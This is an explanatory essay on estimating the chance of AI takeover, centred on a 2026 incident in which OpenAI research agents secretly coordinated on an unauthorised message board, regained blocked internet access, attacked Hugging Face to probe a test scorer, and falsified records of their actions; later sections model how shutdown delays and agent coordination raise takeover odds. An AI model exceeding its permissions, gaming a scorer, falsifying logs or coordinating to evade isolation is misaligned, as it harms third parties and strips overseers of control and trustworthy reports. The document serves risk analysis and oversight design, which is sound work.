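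Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

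The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first note asking other agents for help |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, and they decide that they don't need to stop it |
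| 5 July | A second alert leads OpenAI to take the affected internal service offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and regain access to the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses an attack |
| 19 July | An alert about activity in OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation |
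| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its role |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down the last known version of the research model's family |

Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its role in the attack when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

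The agents were trying to pass the test. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and some of them were probably impossible. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents quickly worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks, but they believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them. METR found that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the attack didn't improve their scores.

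The agents cooperated more than expected. Some risked ruining their own results to gather information for the others. One agent hesitated over an unauthorised step, then went ahead after another told it to. Others recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part, and a few tried to obstruct it.

The outside investigation excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and OpenAI's response. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but METR said the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. The researchers had about 1,300 long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to read them. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, one reader objected to OpenAI's restrictive terms and wanted a neutral investigator with the access and independence of the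 US body that investigates plane crashes.

### Detection without a stop

The attack tests the previous section's idea that the probability of stopping a failure depends separately on detecting it and responding to it. OpenAI had noticed the problem at least three times before the break-in. One team saw the messages in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in. The staff who handled the alert on 27 June identified the message board two weeks before the break-in but let the run continue. The response on 5 July was stronger, but the leaders in charge did not understand that agents were working together, and the tests resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

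We can't infer from this that one detection in four leads to a stop. The four detections were not independent, since they involved related activity at one company, and we are counting them only because the first three failed to prevent a famous incident. Still, they show that an estimate of *q* can be far too high if it assumes that noticing misbehaviour is enough to stop it. AISI, by contrast, ended all its test runs within an hour of an alert.

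Removing the message board on 5 July didn't solve the problem either. The research agents set up a replacement on 8 July by a different method. According to OpenAI's technical report, these agents had been in training while the earlier board existed. Deleting the records that copies leave for one another doesn't remove a habit the model learned in training.

The final detection came eight days after the break-in began. In the previous section's example, a hundred copies together complete ten attempts an hour, and each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding and a 50 per cent chance of leading to a shutdown. An eight-day delay before the shutdown would allow about 1,900 more attempts, making success almost certain. A 30-minute delay would allow five more, and the overall chance of success would be about 7 per cent.

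OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It also says its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That claim is plausible, since other monitoring had already produced alerts, but OpenAI improved the system using what it learned from this incident, so it may do less well with behaviour nobody has seen before.

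### Did the pauses hold?

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and acted on it by locking away the research model, moving staff to safety and security work, and pausing part of its training. Heath (2026) reported the pause on 18 August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold when the company published its findings on 26 August. It restarted that run two days later, according to its *Path to Astra*.

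A second pause followed within weeks. In September another research model exploited a configuration error during training to gain limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* linked the suspension to separate incidents in which agents had probed government websites. Training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

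Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for public release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. But OpenAI later released a successor, GPT-6.2. On 2 December it announced wider access to its Astra models, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

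The pauses therefore lasted for weeks, but some of the controls introduced with them remained. OpenAI kept its models off the internet when training resumed. In November it described a system called Control Room that can stop any of its research models. The Insider's Russian-language article *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that a model stops within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. An AI monitor can order the stop itself, and if Control Room breaks down, all requests to the models are blocked. OpenAI says that such a monitor caught the September incident.

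The 35 seconds don't include noticing a problem and deciding to act, which accounted for most of the delay in July. The whole response could take less than a minute if the monitor identifies the problem at once, but Control Room may save very little time if a person has to judge an ambiguous alert.

Anthropic announced a delay of its own on 30 November. *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would postpone the main training of its next flagship model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its security by then. Smaller research projects continued. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the decision, so it is evidence that a company will slow down as a precaution, but not that it will do so after a warning shot.

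Amodei also argued that voluntary measures were not enough and called for a federal law requiring risk assessments before each training run, public reports of serious incidents, and independent testing. OpenAI's leaders responded the same day by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

Governments had mostly responded with inquiries and voluntary agreements. A US senator, Josh Hawley, opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in September. The Associated Press reported that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies then signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it had no legal force. After a summit that month, the United States announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents. None of this resembles the ban that titotal imagined, but that ban was a response to attacks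 that killed people, and nobody died in the Hugging Face attack.

Commercial pressure makes further pauses harder. Cash.ch's *OpenAI schafft interne Umsatzziele nicht*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier and about 20 per cent below its target. The article attributes much of the shortfall to the slow start of GPT-6.2. A company in that position can afford an 11-day suspension more easily than a long one.

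Whether OpenAI's responses count as stops depends on whether we are asking about one model or any OpenAI model. The July response ended the research model's activity, so *q* eventually took effect for that model. But another OpenAI model was misbehaving two months later. When estimating the chance that *some* OpenAI model eventually does serious harm, a pause counts only as an interruption unless the company also removed the cause.

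### From cheating to takeover

Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote about the incident in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She says that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, it "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. She expects that within six months AIs will be able to establish a *rogue deployment*, meaning copies that run persistently inside an AI company without its knowledge. These copies might then recruit newer models, compromise the company's monitoring and gradually gain control of its research.

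Her argument identifies a plausible route, but an AI halfway along it could have much less than a 50 per cent chance of reaching the end. If a takeover had ten stages and an AI had completed five, even odds at each remaining stage would give it about a 3 per cent chance of finishing. One reader of Cotra's post suggested a simpler description of the incident, in which the agents were trying very hard to complete a task, and communicating and hiding information were useful ways to do so.

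Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, whose systems the agents attacked, saw something similar. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was finding out what it could do, and behaving somewhat cautiously. OpenAI described the incident as an outlier that required impossible tasks, great persistence and messages that led agents away from their goals. It later found that models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. This is a good reason not to apply the July rate to ordinary use, but it is less reassuring about the next powerful model, which OpenAI will also have to test before release.

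The incident could raise or lower the estimated chance that the model would deliberately try to seize power, depending on how such models behave in tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 per cent of models this capable would try to seize power if they had a good opportunity. If such a model had a 10 per cent chance of causing an incident like this in testing, and other models had a 5 per cent chance, the incident would raise the probability that this model would try from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent. But a model with a secret long-term plan might take care to behave well in tests. If its chance of causing an incident were only 1 per cent, the incident would lower the probability to about 0.2 per cent.

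The incident is much better evidence about what AIs can do. Carlsmith had suggested preventing AIs from coordinating as a defence against some kinds of decisive strategic advantage. OpenAI intended its agents to be isolated, yet more than 50 joined the message board within a few hours of its first message. Many of them joined the attack because others had already started it, which is the kind of chain reaction Carlsmith described. The 700 agents also shared discoveries and mostly worked towards the same end, so it would be wrong to count them as 700 independent attempts.

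The comparison with a takeover is weakest on detection. Cotra stresses that the agents were not trying very hard to hide from people. In early July they had used one of OpenAI's internal services so heavily that it stopped working, which an AI with a secret plan would presumably avoid. But they did research ways to falsify records of their own actions to fool the scorer. About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained a falsified entry, and all of these falsifications were small in scale. Given OpenAI's monitoring in July, an AI that used the same methods against human investigators would probably have been harder to catch than these agents were.

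## How can a human success rate be turned into an estimate for an AI?

Suppose small groups with no official position try to seize control of a national government, and about 1 in 200 attempts succeeds. An analyst wants to know how likely an AI would be to do the same. The numbers in this example are illustrative, but a real estimate would involve the same choices in much the same order.

### How the analyst reaches 1 in 200

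The analyst starts with a historian's list of 600 attempts, 9 of which succeeded. Army units backed 100 of the attempts, including 5 of the successes. An AI would start without soldiers, so the analyst excludes these cases from the reference class. That leaves 4 successes in 500 attempts, or 0.8 per cent. Another analyst, who expected the AI to win over a general, could reasonably use the army-backed cases instead and start from 5 per cent.

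The list also misses some failed attempts that history books omit. Police and court files suggest that there were another 300 by groups without army backing. Adding them gives 4 successes in 800 attempts, or 0.5 per cent. With so few successes, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.14 to 1.3 per cent, even if the historian has now found every failure.

A real correction for missing failures could be much larger. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the AI policy research group GovAI, gives the example of the poison ricin. The United States has had about eight public ricin incidents this century, or roughly 0.3 a year. Some specialists told Righetti that more than 10 people a year actually intended to use it, which is more than 30 times as many. If all the unrecorded plots failed, a success rate based on the public incidents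 would be more than 30 times too high.

### A more capable attacker

An AI exactly as capable as the people in these groups would have a 0.5 per cent chance of success in one attempt under similar conditions. The analyst expects the AI to be more capable and guesses that its advantage multiplies the odds of success by 20. The odds rise from 1:199 to 20:199, so the success probability *s* is 20/219, or about 9 per cent.

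This multiplier has weaker support than anything before it, because the historian's list gives one success rate and doesn't show how quickly success rises with capability. For cyberattacks, experts in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) put the probability of success at 25 per cent without a language model, and at 40 to 65 per cent with a model that had mastered Cybench, a set of hacking problems. The odds therefore rise between twofold and nearly sixfold. A multiplier of 20 is large by comparison, though the experts were judging how much AI would help a human attacker, not how well an AI would do alone.

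The estimate also depends on circumstances. Suppose that 100 of the 800 attempts took place during wars or economic collapses, and that these included 3 of the 4 successes. The human success rate is then 3 per cent in a crisis and 1 in 700 at other times. With the twentyfold multiplier, the AI's chance is 38 per cent in a crisis and under 3 per cent otherwise. If the AI meets the same mix of conditions as people did, its average chance is 7 per cent. The simpler calculation gave a slightly higher figure, 9 per cent, because it ignored the fact that extra ability adds proportionally less where the chances were already higher. The analyst keeps the simpler figure, since the multiplier is a guess anyway.

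### Trying, repeating and getting caught

The AI may never try to seize power. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that it wants to and would act on that desire. If this depends on how the developer trained the model, either all copies will have the inclination or none will, so the analyst should multiply the final result by 0.1 once, rather than once for each copy.

If each copy decides separately whether to try, 200 copies would make about 20 attempts on average. With *s* at 0.5 per cent, the chance of at least one success would then be 9.5 per cent, compared with 6.3 per cent if the copies share an inclination. The remaining figures assume that the AI does try.

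If 200 copies of an AI make independent attempts at the same time, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of success, at least one succeeds about 63 per cent of the time. But suppose they all use the same method, which has a 5 per cent chance of being workable. If it is workable, each attempt independently has a 10 per cent chance of success. Each attempt still has a 0.5 per cent chance on average, but the chance of at least one success is only 5 per cent, about the same as for ten fully independent attempts.

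Now suppose the AI makes attempts one after another without limit, and each has a 20 per cent chance (*q* = 0.2) of failing in a way that brings a shutdown. The AI's chance of ever succeeding is then 0.005/0.205, or about 2.4 per cent, and it makes only about five attempts on average. If greater capability raises *s* to 9 per cent and *q* stays the same, the chance of ever succeeding rises to about 31 per cent.

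If a slow response lets the AI make ten more attempts before the shutdown takes effect, its chance of success rises from 2.4 to 7 per cent at human ability, and from 31 to 74 per cent with the capability advantage.

### Which input moves the answer most

The table starts from the series with *s* at 0.5 per cent and *q* at 0.2, and changes one input at a time.

| Change | Chance of eventual success |
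|---|---|
| No change | 2.4% |
| No correction for missing failures (*s* = 0.8%) | 3.8% |
| Army-backed groups as the reference class (*s* = 5%) | 20% |
| Odds of success multiplied by 20 | 31% |
| Attempts only in a crisis | 13% |
| Attempts only outside a crisis | 0.7% |
| One in ten chance that the AI tries at all | 0.24% |
| Shared method, workable 5% of the time | 1.7% |
| Stopping probability of 0.02 | 20% |
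| Shutdown takes effect 200 attempts late | 64% |

The delay has the largest effect, followed by capability. The assumed delay is less extreme than it may look, because the hundred copies in an earlier example completed ten attempts an hour and would make 200 more in 20 hours. The correction for missing failures takes the most archival work but has the smallest effect of the adjustments that raise the estimate.

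This ranking depends on how far the analyst moves each input. Nobody has good evidence about whether an AI would try, and reasonable people could put the chance at one in two or one in 10,000. Because this chance multiplies everything else, it could easily affect the overall probability of a disaster more than the delay does. It matters less to somebody designing a shutdown system, who has to plan for an AI that does try.

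The inputs also interact. A shared method makes little difference in the table because the AI usually gets only about five attempts, but it makes a large difference once the AI is more capable. If the extra ability improves each attempt without making the shared method more likely to be workable, the chance of eventual success is about 4 per cent instead of 31 per cent. Before applying a capability multiplier, the analyst should therefore ask whether the AI could find a better method or only carry out the same one more skilfully.

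### Priors from reference classes

No archive lists previous arrivals of superhuman AI. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), therefore collected other events that resemble it in some respect, to provide starting probabilities, or *priors*, that people could then adjust. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. He used six reference classes:

- the emergence of a much more intelligent species, and its effect on other species
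- other threats that might plausibly cause human extinction, such as asteroids and bioterrorism
- the share of resources that governments and companies control
- earlier inventions that seemed threatening or important
- the harm that existing AI systems have done and the work they could automate
- serious defects in products such as cars and medicines

Even within a single class, the results depend heavily on what counts as a member. About half of all species of large animals died out after humans arrived. If no other primate caused any extinctions, the average is about 6 per cent per species across the eight species of great ape, but about 0.1 per cent across all 450 or so species of primate.

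For inventions, Freitas-Groff had to estimate the rate of an event that has never happened. He used a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which treats the unknown rate as more likely to be near 0 or 1 than in the middle. After *k* events in *n* trials, the estimated rate is:

(*k* + 0.5) / (*n* + 1)

No invention has caused human extinction, so *k* is zero. His estimates of the chance that a threatening invention does so range from 0.6 per cent to 6.3 per cent, depending on whether he counts single inventions or broad categories of them. Working backwards through the formula gives about 81 trials for the lower figure and 7 for the higher. Both estimates use the same history and differ only in what counts as a trial.

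The choice of prior also matters. Laplace's rule, which starts by treating all rates as equally likely, would give about 1.2 and 11 per cent, nearly twice as much. With hundreds of recorded successes the two methods would agree almost exactly, but with none the estimate depends heavily on the prior. Nobody would have survived to record an extinction, so a record without any is weaker evidence of safety than a similar record for, say, plane crashes.

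Across all the classes, Freitas-Groff's priors for AI-caused human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. His priors for the share of humanity's present resources that AI would control ranged from 5 to 60 per cent. The average depends heavily on the type of mean used. The weighted arithmetic mean of his 50-year extinction estimates is nearly 4 per cent, but the geometric mean, which a few high values affect much less, is about 0.03 per cent.

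Critics call this sort of argument "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep proposing a class that supports its view. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that listing them shows which ones a high or low estimate depends on. His list includes what humans did to other animals, and a reader who gives that class more weight should worry more about AI.

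His reply is fair, but the priors have a different limitation here. They estimate the final outcome directly from a class of events, without separate inputs for the number of attempts, the chance of success in each or the risk of detection, so we can't use them to estimate how much a faster shutdown would help.

### Models that multiply attempts by success

Righetti's bioterrorism model does separate some of these inputs. It covers one narrow threat, in which an individual or a group of up to five people engineers a virus that causes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. The model multiplies six factors:

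1. the number of people with the relevant education and enough money
2. the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory
3. the share of those who could also overcome practical obstacles, including the police
4. the yearly chance that such a person tries
5. the chance that a release becomes an epidemic
6. the number of deaths if it does

Righetti then imagines an AI that enables an extra 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and can also help plan an attack.

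| | Baseline | With the AI, before any safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out the technical and practical steps | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| 90 per cent range for that chance | 0.02–1.4% | 0.15–13% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

In Righetti's model, the number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk rises only sevenfold. This is because most of the newly capable people are not specialists, and he thinks laboratory biologists with doctorates are several times more likely than non-specialists to try. His model therefore keeps ability separate from the decision to act, as the invented case does.

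The yearly number of attempts is the number of capable people multiplied by the tiny chance that each one tries in a given year. Repeated efforts by the same person affect the laboratory success rate. Righetti estimates that about half of would-be attackers give up with each doubling of the time required, so an AI would have to help novices succeed within a few months to change the total much.

For the practical obstacles, he compared several historical success rates. Terrorists obtained a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in 263 of 581 recorded attempts, or 45 per cent. Individuals seeking biological agents succeeded in 10 of 48. Elaborate robberies succeeded in 18 of 23 cases, and plots to assassinate American presidents since the Second World War injured the target in 2 of 32. He treated the robberies as an upper limit and the assassination plots as a lower one, giving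 a range of 6 to 78 per cent. He then raised his estimates above those for the general population, because someone skilled enough to make a virus would probably be better than average at the other steps too.

In this model, detection lowers one person's chance of success but leaves everyone else free to try. This assumption is reasonable for unconnected individuals, but not for copies of an AI that one developer can shut down together.

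*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks built for SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. The attacks range from amateur phishing to espionage by leading states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage per success. The probability of success is the product of the probabilities of each step in the attack, given that the previous step succeeded.

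Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how the factors in one of the risk models would change if attackers had an AI that could solve particular test problems. For the other risk models, Murray and colleagues had a language model play five different experts and make the estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, describes how the language model considers the lowest and highest plausible success rates and gives reasons for its estimates.

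In seven of the nine models, the AI of autumn 2025 increased the expected damage. More attempts per attacker were never the largest cause of the change. The simulated experts thought that attackers lacked the infrastructure for many more attempts and that the police would be more likely to detect them if they made more. Detection can therefore limit the number of attempts, but it can also make a step in the attack fail. To avoid counting detection twice, Murray and colleagues sometimes assumed that attackers always succeeded at the step of evading defences. As in Righetti's model, one attacker's exposure doesn't stop the others.

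Both models estimate expected harm, which suits crimes whose damage adds up but isn't enough for a takeover. In the invented case, multiplying 200 attempts by the success probability gives one expected success whether or not the copies share a method. If a single success would be irreversible, the analyst needs the chance of at least one, which is 63 per cent if the copies don't share a method and 5 per cent if they do.

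### The charge of false precision

Many people distrust numbers like these. The figure of 31 per cent comes from a short list of successes, a guessed multiplier and an assumed stopping probability, yet it looks like a measurement. Righetti notes that two experts on nuclear terrorism, Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, reached very different conclusions with similar models. Forecasts of very rare events are also hard to check, because a decade without a disaster is almost as likely if the yearly risk is 1 per cent as if it is one in a million.

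The SaferAI results also support the critics' case. In the one model that both groups assessed, the human experts expected a much larger increase in risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. In the model of state espionage, the estimated risk fell when attackers used AI. The simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder skilled spies, but the estimate also fell partly because they gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the averages. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

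The usual reply is that people who refuse to state a rate still assume one. Suppose a regulator approves an AI that could make 200 independent attempts at once, and calls the risk negligible, meaning below 1 per cent even if the AI tries. This is true only if *s* is below about 1 in 20,000, a hundredth of the human rate in the example. The regulator may have good reasons for assuming such a low rate, but nobody can examine them until the regulator states the assumption. Somebody who cites one famous conqueror and calls for every such AI to be switched off is also assuming a rate, and nobody can examine the reasons for it until it is stated.

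Explicit numbers also make mistakes easier to find. Righetti's summary tables label one row as the share of attackers who "would still be caught or stopped", but he uses it as the share who succeed, multiplying 33,000 biologists by 65 per cent to get about 22,000 who could carry out an attack. Readers can correct this error because he gives the figures, but they could have missed it in an essay that said only that practical obstacles were "significant".

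The reply goes a little too far, because some decisions don't depend on a particular rate. A developer that can install a fast shutdown system cheaply should probably do so whether the risk is 1 in 50 or 1 in 5,000. For more expensive measures, a developer can use numbers to compare the risk with a stated limit. Righetti values the 12,000 extra deaths a year in his AI scenario at about $100 billion, which he says would meet the definition of severe harm in OpenAI's safety framework.

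A range shows the uncertainty better than a single figure. In the invented case, the analyst might vary the human success rate from 0.14 to 1.3 per cent, the capability multiplier from 5 to 50, and the stopping probability from 0.5 down to 0.05. The AI's chance of eventual success then ranges from about 1.4 per cent to 89 per cent. Reaching either extreme requires the errors in all three inputs to push the result the same way, which is unlikely if the errors are unrelated. Righetti and the SaferAI team therefore draw many random combinations of inputs and report the spread of results.

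A comparison of two scenarios can be more reliable than the estimate for either. Righetti's two ranges for the yearly risk overlap, but many of the uncertain inputs, such as how deadly an epidemic would be, are the same in both scenarios and can't explain the difference. In the invented case, removing a delay long enough for ten attempts lowers the AI's chance of success from 8 to 1.4 per cent at the bottom of the range, and from 99.9 to 89 per cent at the top. The analyst can recommend a faster shutdown without knowing which end of the range is closer to the truth, but can't promise that it would be enough.
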